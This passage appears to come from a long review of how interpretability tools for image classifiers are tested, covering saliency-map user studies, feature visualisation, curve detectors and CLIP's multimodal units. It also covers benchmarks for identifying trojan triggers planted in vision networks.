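On ImageNet, similar photographs helped significantly more than Grad-CAM, and the three kinds of heatmap didn't differ significantly. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or similar photographs than with confidence alone. The network was wrong on two thirds of the images, so a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. Everyone judging dog breeds did worse than that on average, which suggests they trusted the network too much.

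The mix of images affects the conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues also analysed their results without the altered photographs, weighting the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, a rule that automatically accepted labels above a fixed confidence was then right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those who saw heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time. Even people who saw the heatmap that ignored the classifier beat the automatic rule by at least six points, so the heatmaps may have helped by drawing attention to the object, which requires no information about the network.

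Among 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision, the five who used Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time. The groups are too small to measure the gap precisely, but lay participants also did worse with the heatmaps.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether heatmaps that agreed better with human-drawn boxes were more helpful. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations between three such scores and people's accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.22. In every other case they lay between −0.12 and 0.07. All three scores measure agreement with annotations, and the study didn't include deletion or ROAR, so it is limited evidence against automatic scores in general, although it is often quoted that way. Only about two people judged each combination of image and heatmap, so the accuracy for a single image was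 very noisy, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. The 2021 usefulness study by Colin and colleagues is better evidence about automatic scores in general, because it compared whole methods and used standard faithfulness measures.

The two studies also set different tasks. In one, people judged whether a label was right, which depends on knowing what the labelled object, such as a lorikeet, looks like. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap doesn't provide that knowledge. In the usefulness study, people predicted the classifier's answers, which depends more directly on understanding the classifier. Heatmaps helped with the husky and wolf classifier and with leaves that untrained people can't classify, but not with predicting a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet.

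A likely reason is that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. The location reveals the mistake when the network relies on snow instead of the dog, but not when it confuses two breeds, because the heatmap covers the dog whichever breed it predicts. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps for dog breeds often marked a broad region of the body without picking out a feature that distinguishes the breed.

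Explanations can also make people too trusting. In the 2021 heatmap study, people shown an explanation for an altered photograph of a dog tended to accept the network's wrong answer. HIVE (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested Grad-CAM and three other kinds of visual explanation on nearly 1,000 participants. It found that explanations increased people's trust even in incorrect predictions and did not enable them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

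### Performance and preference in recent work

Several papers from 2026 also involve people, but ask for their opinions of the maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) changed the networks instead of the saliency method, using adversarial training and then adding a filter that blurs the activations in an early layer. In their study, 65 participants rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and more trustworthy. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that users found MorphoSHAP's explanations easy to use and preferred them to standard ones. These ratings measure plausibility. Neither result shows that anyone could predict a network's answers better or catch more of its errors, and HIVE gives a reason to be wary of trust as a goal.

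Bhusal and colleagues' automatic scores show that sparsity and stability, both desirable in a saliency map, can conflict. On a dataset of clothing images, adversarial training made gradient maps more concentrated, raising their sparsity score from 0.54 to 0.74. It also made them less stable, meaning that they changed more for a given change in the network's output (13.1 against 11.0, where lower is better). Blurring the activations recovered more than half of the lost stability and kept nearly all the sparsity. However, the kind of training that produced the maps people trusted more can also make a network much less reliable. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 96.3% with ordinary training to 66.6% with adversarial training and blurring combined. The paper measures faithfulness with ROAD, which tends to give blurred maps better scores and is therefore a doubtful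 test of a method that involves smoothing.

Newer automatic benchmarks mostly refine the deletion test. To test a saliency map for the question "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", Elisha and colleagues remove the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 10% and record the gap between the two classes' probabilities. If the map is good, removing these pixels should shift the gap towards the shih-tzu. They also group ImageNet classes so that they can test explanations for dogs in general, and they apply the new scores to ten saliency methods on four network architectures. These tests fit the question much better than earlier ones did, but they still rely on images with blacked-out regions.

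Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) combine several of these approaches in *ConEx*. Their method highlights named parts, such as a yellow beak. They evaluate it by removing pixels, by measuring how well its maps outline objects, and by asking people how interpretable it is. They also test it on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed without leaving unnatural holes. ConEx did better than earlier methods on all of these tests. The outlining score is the least informative result, because ConEx learns its concepts with help from a separate model that outlines objects, and some of its advantage there may come from that model rather than from what the classifier computes.

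## Can the tools find a fault that was put there on purpose?

Training a fault into a network on purpose gives researchers a known answer to check explanations against, which they don't have in advance for an ordinary hidden unit. Suppose a network labels any photograph with a smiley-face sticker in it "bullfrog". The sticker is the fault's trigger. If people can name the sticker after seeing an explanation of the "bullfrog" output, they have learned something true about the network from the explanation. Security researchers call such faults trojans or backdoors. Like many real faults, they barely affect a network's test score, because the test photographs don't contain the trigger.

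The answer key covers only the planted fault. The network also recognises real bullfrogs, so a picture of a frog would faithfully explain the output but miss the sticker.

### Twelve faults in one network

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained 12 faults into a ResNet50. Four were triggered by a sticker, such as a smiley face or a clownfish, and four by a visual style, such as a photograph redrawn with the texture of elephant skin. The other four were triggered by an everyday object in the scene: a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a doughnut. Together the faults lowered the network's accuracy on normal photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

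The researchers compared nine ways of producing images for the class that each fault leads to, without using any photographs known to contain the trigger. Four used feature visualisation, applied to either the output unit or hidden units, with either the 2017 Fourier method or a CPPN, a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position. Most of the others looked for a patch that would make the network output the fault's class, such as "bullfrog", when pasted onto an unrelated photograph. One adjusted the patch's pixels directly, and two used an image generator to make the patch look more like an object. SNAFUE searched 265,457 real image patches for those that the network represented most like the synthetic ones. TABOR, a method from security research, looked for small triggers.

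For each method, 100 people saw ten images per fault and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A tenth group of 100 saw images from all nine methods. The table shows the average result for each type of fault.

| Images | Stickers | Styles | Objects | All 12 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from an image generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Patch from a retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
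| Real patches (SNAFUE) | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Output unit, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Patch from adjusted pixels | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Hidden units, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Output unit, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Hidden units, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The best single method reached 47%, and the combination reached 49%. Both figures are averages, and results varied widely by type of fault. People who saw all the images identified stickers and objects about 70% of the time, but did worse than chance on styles. No method reliably revealed a style. TABOR reached 27% on styles, but its images resembled noise, which Casper and colleagues suspect happened to look more like the correct option than the others.

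The prior made a large difference to the results for the output unit. For the same unit in the same network, people did no better than guessing with the Fourier images but were right 37% of the time with the CPPN images. A researcher who tried only the Fourier method might have concluded that the output unit contained no information about the faults.

Visualising hidden units didn't help. Casper and colleagues chose ten units by doubling the activation of each unit in the second-to-last layer and keeping those that most increased the target class's score. With the CPPN, images of these units did worse than images of the output unit, and with the Fourier method both performed at chance. The researchers think the network recognises a trigger through many units together, and that images of single units add distractions. The selection may also have missed the right units, because it used ordinary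 validation photographs. A unit that responds only to the smiley sticker has zero activation on those photographs, so doubling it doesn't change the score. Some hidden-unit runs also failed and produced plain grey images.

For each of the eight sticker and object triggers, at least one method enabled 69% or more of people to identify the trigger. But the best method varied unpredictably from trigger to trigger. The original generator's images enabled 98% of people to identify the fork, but the retrained generator's images enabled only 1% to do so. Someone investigating an unknown fault wouldn't know which set of images to trust. Showing all nine sets together was a reasonable compromise, but only 35% of people then identified the strawberry sticker, compared with 69% who saw the retrained generator's images alone.

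The researchers also tried replacing people with CLIP. It did worse than people, and its ranking of the methods was nearly the reverse of theirs. Its average confidence in the correct trigger was highest, at 21%, for Fourier images of the output unit, and lowest, at 6%, for the generator patches that helped people most.

### Saliency maps with the trigger in view

A saliency map explains the output for one photograph, so it can't reveal a trigger that isn't in the photograph. Casper and colleagues therefore tested 16 saliency methods on 100 photographs that contained a sticker, and correlated each map with a mask of the sticker's position. They did this for the ResNet50 and for a VGG network with the same faults, and used a simple edge detector for comparison.

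Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods were modestly better on average, and the rest were not.

The scoring probably explains part of this result. Suppose a sticker covers 8% of a photograph, and a map marks one in ten of the sticker's pixels and nothing else. A viewer would find the sticker at once, but the map's correlation with a solid mask of the sticker would be only about 0.3. Occlusion covers whole patches, so its maps contain solid areas that match the mask better. The experiment is good evidence that most of the maps outlined the sticker poorly, but weaker evidence that a person looking at them would have missed it.

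### The 2024 competition

The benchmark's organisers then invited other researchers to beat 49%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Jieun Yun's team set a new record with a modified version of the retrained generator.

The network also contained four object faults whose triggers the organisers kept secret. Entrants could use any method to name the triggers, but had no list of options to choose from. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson named all four. Two other entries, one of which used prototype generation, named three.

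The fifth entry used SNAFUE and found only the spoon. For the fault that led to "punching bag", the entrant guessed boxing gloves. The network may well associate boxing gloves with punching bags, since they often appear together. If so, SNAFUE had found an association the network learned from ordinary photographs, and the entrant had no way to tell it from the planted one.

Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, uses words instead of pictures. It trains a linear map from CLIP's representations to the activations h in one layer of the faulty network. Putting the word "carrot" through CLIP and then through this map gives a direction v in the layer. The network's sensitivity to carrots for a class with score f is then

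v · ∂f/∂h

which measures how much the class score rises when the activations move slightly in the "carrot" direction. Nicolson had a language model list words related to the ImageNet classes, calculated the sensitivity for each word, and subtracted the same quantity for a normal network. Words with a large difference were the suspects.

Both entries that found all four triggers used a normal network. Yun's team compared which classes the faulty and normal networks confused. Having a normal network is a major advantage, and someone investigating a real fault may not have one. If a network has learned to recognise wolves by snow because its training photographs show wolves in snow, another network trained on those photographs will probably have learned the same thing, and comparing the two would not reveal the fault.

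MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks TextCAVs third out of four entries in the test with ordinary participants. The two results are compatible because an expert can test one word after another and follow up the promising ones, whereas participants saw only the top five words for each class.

The competition entries had no more success with styles. Moore and Shriver, whose team named three of the secret triggers, published automatic captions of the triggers they reconstructed. The caption for the smiley sticker describes a yellow object with a face, but the one for the elephant-skin style describes a plate of food with bananas. Casper and colleagues suggest that current methods may be unable to show styles clearly, or that participants may be unable to recognise them.

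### Telling a faulty network from a normal one

People need a reason to suspect a fault before they can identify it. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether pictures from a faulty network look different from those of normal networks. They used 12 normal ResNet50s that differed only in their random seed, and 24 anomalous ones.

Ten of the anomalous networks had unusual training that affected how they handled all images, such as adversarial training or training on noisy images. The others behaved normally on most images. Six of these had backdoors, four were trained on photographs with the class's number printed in a corner, three were trained without photographs of one class, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces.

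For each picture z from an anomalous network, the researchers calculated

anomaly score = (average distance from z to the normal networks' pictures) / (average distance between the normal networks' pictures)

They measured distance with a model designed to match people's judgements of similarity. A method counted as detecting a network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than every normal network's. Four of the five methods were saliency methods. The fifth, caricatures, is a form of feature visualisation that starts from a photograph and generates an image that exaggerates the pattern of activations the photograph causes in a layer.

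| Method | Unusual training (10) | Backdoor (6) | Printed number (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Pictures therefore revealed the anomalies that a drop in test accuracy would usually have revealed anyway, but missed at least half of the subtler ones.

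A second test used 40 normal photographs and 40 on which the network behaved abnormally, for example because they contained the backdoor's trigger. The researchers calculated how often an abnormal photograph had a higher anomaly score than a normal one, so guessing would give 50%. For backdoors, all four saliency methods achieved 94% or more, while caricatures from most layers did much worse. Across all methods and anomalies, 54% of the results were between 40% and 60%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from guessing.

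Integrated gradients detected only one of the six backdoored networks in the first test, but picked out the photographs containing the trigger almost perfectly in the second. The results differ because the first test used ordinary photographs, without the trigger. The method responds to the trigger when it is in the photograph, but someone who already has such photographs needs little further work to find it.

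Denain and Steinhardt describe their tests as deliberately easy, so failing them is stronger evidence than passing them. Real networks differ in design and training as well as in random seed, and half of the backdoors were much less stealthy than real ones would be. But the pictures may not be to blame for the missing-class result. A network trained without backpacks can still learn the same edges, straps and textures from other classes, so faithful pictures of its hidden layers would look normal. Denain and Steinhardt also suggest that removing a class has little effect on the features a network learns.

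### Cues that nobody suspects

These distance scores don't measure what a person would notice. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the classifier's labels and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale.

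Some classifiers worked properly. Others had been trained on wrong labels, had lost the weights in their last layer, or were shown breeds they had not been trained on. People rejected these faulty classifiers mainly because the predicted labels were wrong, and they made little use of the maps.

A classifier that relied on the background was a better test of the maps, because it could give correct labels for the wrong reason. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for a sound classifier. With integrated gradients, both classifiers had a median rating of 3. Most participants reported that the maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some of them still recommended the classifier.

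The same paper scored 15 saliency methods on a classifier trained with every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The network had clearly learned the backgrounds, because it classified pictures of sky and bamboo alone with 97% accuracy. When the answer key marked the whole background evenly, the squared and variance versions of SmoothGrad scored 0.06 and 0.08, and the other 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. When the key was weighted by each method's own map of the empty background, those two versions, which had also done best under ROAR, scored highest, at 0.89 and 0.98. Testers therefore have to decide what a correct map would look like, even when the fault is planted. The second key partly compares a method with itself, so high scores on it mainly show that the map stays the same when the animal is added.

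In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much it helps to know what fault to look for. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs to rely on a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images produced the associated class more than 85% of the time, and required normal networks to give that class no more than 10% of the time.

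Saliency maps could confirm that a network relied on a cue when the researchers knew what the cue was and could see it. The maps were less effective when the cue was blur. They also sometimes highlighted a cue in a network that didn't use it. On images without the cue, maps from faulty and normal networks were too similar to reveal the fault reliably.

The 2022 paper also includes a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one group about possible cues but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, scores for named concepts, or no explanation. Only the concept scores helped people detect the fault, and only when they had been warned and the cue was visible.

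The concept method TCAV, the predecessor of TextCAVs, requires example images of each concept, so researchers can use it to test for a fault they already suspect but can't easily use it to come up with new suspicions. TextCAVs makes this testing much easier because it requires only a word, but someone or something still has to suggest the word.

These results seem to conflict with the 2021 usefulness study, in which heatmaps helped people with the husky and wolf classifier, but there the snow was visible in the photographs people learned from. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) criticises tests that show people only images containing the fault, since in practice someone has to find those images first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, proposing a score that can compare different types of explanation and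 arguing that some may be effective even for unknown cues. Such a score can show that an explanation contains information about the fault, but finding out whether people would notice it requires a study with people.

### Automatic detectors and written descriptions

Some later work automates the search. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a large collection of automatic detectors that teams submitted to a public challenge. The report treats detecting a fault and making it understandable to people as separate problems. It also separately considers how well detectors perform on "natural trojans", which are similar weaknesses that nobody planted.

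*DEXTER* (2025), which searches for a text prompt whose images activate a chosen class, is one of a group of systems that describe a classifier's biases in words. A written description saves people from having to recognise a strange image, but it adds a step at which the explanation can go wrong. In 2023, Casper and colleagues used one model to caption sets of images that SNAFUE had found, then used ChatGPT to summarise the captions. The summaries correctly identified cats and children. For a set of red and orange cars that caused the network to predict fiddler crabs, the summary named the objects but not all of the qualities that mattered. Models now describe images much better, but a more fluent description of the wrong feature would be harder to catch. Planted faults are a natural test for these systems because the tester can compare the description with the known trigger.

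### Are real faults harder to find?

Casper and colleagues warn that a network tends to learn a planted association unusually strongly, so a real fault may be harder to find. In their own results, however, stronger associations weren't consistently easier to find. The sticker triggers worked at least 92% of the time and the object triggers only 31% to 43%, but the best methods revealed the objects more often. This may be because image generators trained on photographs draw objects well. The answer options were words for the objects but pictures for the stickers, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

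The options also helped people by suggesting answers. Someone who sees a vague yellow disc might not think of a smiley face unless it is on the list. Casper and colleagues chose wrong options that resembled the trigger in colour or meaning, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The secret triggers are better evidence because entrants had to name them without a list. However, entrants knew that each trigger was an object. The published results also list only successful entries, so they don't show how often attempts fail.

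Twelve faults are also too few for precise comparisons. When shown CPPN images of the output unit, between 73% and 97% of people identified each of three stickers, but only 1% identified the fourth, a strawberry. With a different fourth sticker, the method's average could easily have been 20 points higher.

Participants also knew that every question had an answer, and the images already came from the right class. In practice, an investigator may have to check every class without knowing whether any has a fault. The network had 16 faults, including the secret ones, each leading to a different one of its 1,000 classes. An investigator who wrongly suspected 5% of the other 984 classes would have about 49 false leads and at most 16 real ones.

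False leads matter less if they are easy to check, as they are for some kinds of fault. Casper and colleagues also used SNAFUE to look in a ResNet-18 for faults that nobody had planted. They pasted the patches it found onto photographs of one class and counted how often the network switched its prediction to another, similar class. Of 50,000 patches, 6.9% succeeded at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from photographs of the second class. For example, adding a cat to a photograph of an envelope could make the network classify it as a carton.

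The pasting test shows that a patch changes the network's answer, but not which part of the patch is responsible. One set of patches made the network mistake one breed of dog, the redbone, for another, the vizsla. Several contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and Casper and colleagues couldn't tell from the images which of these mattered.

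## What have feature visualisations taught us about networks, and how was it confirmed?

Feature visualisation has contributed to several well-supported discoveries about trained networks. In each case, the convincing evidence came from another test, such as drawing new images, editing a photograph or reading the network's weights. The synthetic image suggested what to test, though sometimes exemplars had already suggested it.

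### Curve detectors

An early layer of Inception V1 contains ten units that appear to detect curves, each at a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found that the synthetic images for these units always show curves, even when the optimisation penalised the images for resembling one another. The images also show contrasting colours on either side of the curve and short lines at right angles to it.

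The photographs that most strongly activate a unit could have been misleading on their own. For one of these units, number 379, many of them show clocks, which have hands and numerals as well as a curved rim. The synthetic images suggested that only the curve mattered, and the researchers tested this in several ways. Olah and colleagues describe the evidence from the weights, and *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes the researchers' hand-built replacement for the units.

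| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Label over 800 photograph patches by hand, without seeing unit 379's activations | Patches with different labels had clearly different activations |
| Rotate photographs that activate one unit | Its activation falls as that of the unit for the next orientation rises |
| Draw curves of many orientations and radii | Activations reach 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, but only near the expected orientation |
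| Draw angles, then round them off | Activation rises as the corner becomes more like a curve |
| Read the weights from the previous layer | Strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors lie along the shape of the curve |
| Set the weights by hand to detect curves | The artificial units approximate the real ones across a range of orientations and radii |

The drawn curves are especially persuasive because they contain no clocks. If the unit had needed hands or numerals, it would have responded weakly.

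The hand-labelling results are less clear. *Curve Detectors* weights each activation level by how often it occurs, to estimate how much each kind of patch contributes to the unit's total output. Curves and imperfect curves contributed 55%, so nearly half came from patches in which the labeller had seen no suitable curve. The researchers attribute this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. Labelling errors are plausible, since the labeller had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. When the researchers visualised what had activated the unit in these patches, many contained faint curves. But the visualisations show the earlier units that feed into unit 379, and many of those units detect lines and curves themselves, so the visualisations may look curved whatever the patch contains. A second person labelling the same patches would have been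 a more independent check.

The researchers also give no figure for how many curves the unit misses, because clear curves are so rare that most of the apparent misses would be labelling errors. Suppose 100 patches in a million contain a suitable curve and the unit fires strongly for all of them. If the labeller mistakes 1% of the other patches for curves, that adds about 10,000 false curves, and the unit will appear to miss about 99% of all the patches labelled as curves.

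The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could change the activation by several standard deviations, which was not apparent from the synthetic images. The units are therefore more fragile than a label like "curve detector" implies.

Later work found similar features without synthetic images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* identified curve features in a vision transformer from exemplars, then repeated the orientation test. Each feature responded to a particular angle, and together they covered all angles. The transformer builds these features much as Inception V1 does, combining colour contrasts into lines and lines into curves. In Inception V1 itself, a sparse autoencoder revealed a curve detector for an orientation that no single unit covers.

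### Units that respond to words and pictures

Some units in CLIP respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes one that responds to spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". According to the paper's list of contributions, two of the researchers discovered this unit in exemplars. Synthetic images came later, when the team surveyed thousands of units using them alongside exemplars and pictures of English words.

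In a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer, the researchers judged 76% to be interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%) and 18% to be polysemantic. They couldn't interpret the remaining 6%. These figures show how often a unit seemed to make sense to the researchers, and the interpretations still needed testing.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports tests of what a few units respond to. The researchers labelled about 650 images that activated one unit to different degrees. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Donald Trump. The unit also responded, less strongly, to photographs of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

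The same kind of test showed that a unit's strongest responses can give a poor idea of its usual behaviour. A unit for part of Africa responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are much more common, it seemed to respond mostly to people's ethnicity. The researchers found this by labelling more than 400 images from across the range of activations. Synthetic images and top exemplars show only the top of that range, so neither would have revealed this.

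The researchers did learn something new from one synthetic image. The image for a South African unit contained the word "Imbewu", which they learned was the title of a South African television drama. They had no reason to include it in a list of English words, although they might have come across it in exemplars.

Text written on an image can override the image's contents when CLIP classifies it. With "iPod" written eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, also reports that a unit for finance responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and that adding the string to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Handwritten labels on real objects often changed CLIP's classification too.

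These errors are strong evidence because the researchers predicted them from what they had learned about the model, and they would be unlikely to show up on an ordinary test set. But the prediction didn't depend on synthetic images. According to the paper's list of contributions, one of CLIP's developers had already noticed that the model was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the team discovered that the model used text to classify images.

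CLIP can recognise some things that don't correspond to any single unit. OpenAI reports that the model often recognises photographs taken in San Francisco, but its researchers couldn't find a San Francisco unit. They also had trouble getting feature visualisation to work on the largest CLIP models, for reasons they didn't understand.

### Activation atlases

Unlike visualisations of single units, an activation atlas shows which combinations of units a network typically uses, by mapping the combinations that occur when it processes a large set of photographs.

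*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes the method. The researchers ran a million ImageNet photographs through Inception V1 and recorded the activations of a layer's units at one random position in each. An algorithm arranged the million sets of activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and generated an image for each average. If v is the average and h the activations that the synthetic image produces, they maximised

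(h·v) cosⁿθ

where θ is the angle between h and v. The cosine factor discourages images that activate the right units in the wrong proportions. The researchers also estimated which class each cell most supported, from how much the class scores would change with its activations.

The atlas suggested how the network tells similar classes apart. In one middle layer, cells showing windows, cranes and water supported "fireboat". The window cells supported "streetcar" even more strongly, so the network seemed to separate the two classes partly by whether the background was water or buildings.

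For another pair of classes, the researchers used the atlas to find that adding a picture of a baseball could change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". This change confirms that the baseball matters, but a single example doesn't show how often this works or whether another ball would have had the same effect.

Averaging can also produce misleading images, because a cell's average may not match any of the photographs it was computed from. The researchers noticed that people in the atlas had uniform skin colour and suspected that this reflected the training photographs. That is plausible, but averaging over many people could also make them look more alike.

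The same map could show photographs instead of synthetic images. This would show which images the network treats as similar and avoid the problem with averages, but viewers would have to work out for themselves what the photographs in a cell have in common.

### A missing bird and swapped colours

Synthetic images can be especially useful when something expected is missing from them. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe images generated to make a captioning model output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees but no birds, which suggested that the model could output this caption without a bird in the image.

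The survey shows a test of this on a real photograph of a bird on a branch. The model described the photograph correctly, but still reported a bird after the bird was edited out. The edit changed little else, so this tests the suspicion directly. It also makes the image generator an unlikely explanation for the missing birds. But the survey shows only one edited photograph, so it doesn't establish how often the model makes this mistake.

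Exemplars would probably not have led anyone to suspect the fault, because most photographs that the model captions as a bird on a branch presumably do contain a bird. Someone could have found the fault by looking through the model's incorrect captions, but only if the test set included enough photographs of bare branches.

The survey gives a similar example for a network that recognises activities in videos. The synthetic videos looked like unrelated frames from the same activity, such as a basketball game, which suggested that the network ignored the order of events. The researchers then shuffled the frames of real videos, and the network's top answers stayed much the same.

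Nguyen and colleagues also propose using feature visualisation to find programming errors. For example, a bug might reorder the red, green and blue channels of every image before it reaches the network. The network can learn from the altered images, so its accuracy may give little sign of the problem. But the synthetic images would show the wrong colours, as they did in the earlier test of DGN-AM, when the researchers swapped the channels on purpose.

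Exemplars wouldn't reveal the error, because the original files have normal colours. Feature visualisation would, but only if the optimisation skips the faulty step. Suppose the software turns a red apple, with colour values (1, 0, 0), into a green one, (0, 1, 0). An image optimised at the network's input will show a green apple. If the researcher instead optimises the image before it goes through the faulty software, the result will be a red apple, and the error will stay hidden. Displaying the numbers that enter the network would be a simpler check, although someone would have to think of doing it.

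### Recording from real neurons

Neuroscientists looked for images that make individual neurons fire long before anyone did this for artificial networks. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel found a neuron in a cat's visual cortex that responded to a bar of light at a particular angle. Activation maximisation is a way to find such images without first guessing what a neuron might respond to.

Researchers cannot calculate a gradient for a real neuron. Instead, they can train an artificial network to predict the neuron's recorded responses, generate an image that maximises the prediction, and show that image to the animal. They can also show the animal a batch of generated images and use the neuron's responses to choose the next batch. In the first approach, recording the neuron's response to the image tests the prediction, because an image that strongly activates the artificial network may have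 little effect on the neuron.

Nguyen and colleagues report that two teams used image generators, including the one from DGN-AM, to produce images for neurons in live macaques. For neurons that earlier experiments had linked to faces, the images showed eyes. This agreement is useful because the earlier evidence didn't depend on the generator. Other images resembled monkeys and human nurses that the animal often saw. That resemblance is a viewer's interpretation, and testing it would require comparing the neuron's responses to photographs of those nurses and of strangers.

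Researchers have since used models to generate images for more than 1,200 neurons in V4, an intermediate area of the macaque visual cortex, and confirmed by recording from the animals that the images activate the neurons. For an artificial unit, a researcher can confirm this by running the network once. In both cases, finding out which part of the image matters requires further tests.

It is natural to judge a synthetic image by how far it raises a neuron's response above the best response to a photograph. But this gain depends on how many photographs the animal has seen. If responses follow an exponential distribution, the expected maximum from n photographs is about

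average response × (ln n + 0.58)

This maximum is about 7.5 times the average response for 1,000 photographs and 14.4 times for a million. A synthetic image that produced ten times the average response would therefore exceed the best of 1,000 photographs but not the best of a million. An experimenter can show an animal only a limited number of images, while a researcher can easily run a million photographs through a classifier. Synthetic images therefore have a greater advantage over exemplars in neuroscience than in the study of classifiers.

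In *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream*, Wang and Ponce (2022) started from images that maximised a neuron's response and measured how the response changed as they altered the images. The response fell smoothly from its peak, in a bell shape. Geirhos and colleagues proved that a maximum alone can't guarantee good predictions for other images, but the image at the peak is much more informative if the neuron's response is known to fall smoothly with distance from that one peak.

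A neuron's peak response doesn't describe everything it does. Recordings from V4 have shown that some images push a neuron's response well below its usual level, and that predicting its responses requires knowing these images as well as the ones that excite it most. *Feature Visualization* notes that optimisation can produce a very negative example as well as a positive one, but researchers usually show only the positive one.

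### Checking features in vision transformers

Studies increasingly visualise the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single units, but they differ in how thoroughly they check what the features mean. In their 2026 study of DINOv3, Zhou and colleagues show synthetic images for one feature that seems to detect heart shapes and another that seems to detect wings. They caution that these labels are summaries for the reader, since nobody has a correct label for either feature.

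They did check that the images activated the features about as strongly as the top photographs did. They also measured how much raters' descriptions of the images varied, which was slightly less for EnergyDPS (0.25) than for Diffexplainer (0.26) or MACO (0.29). But people can agree on a wrong interpretation. If a feature responds to the curved edge of a wing, every rater may write "wing". Drawing similar curves without feathers would help show whether the feature responds to the curve or the wing, just as researchers used drawings without clocks for unit 379. As in most studies of newer methods, the ratings didn't include exemplars for comparison.

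*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports more direct tests, although it relies on exemplars and not synthetic images. The researchers labelled about 6,600 features in a supervised vision transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP. They then looked for circuits, small sets of connected features that account for a model's answer. They kept the features in a circuit, replaced the others with their median activations, and calculated

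faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with no features) / (full score − score with no features)

If the full model gives a class a score of 10, the model with every feature replaced gives it 2, and the circuit gives it 9, the circuit's faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 7/8, or 88%. The table shows averages for 1,500 photographs and a range of circuit sizes.

| What the circuit contains | Supervised transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
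|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Important single units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Important sparse-autoencoder features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

These scores show that the chosen features account for most of the answer, but they don't measure whether the labels are right, since shuffling all the labels would leave the scores unchanged.

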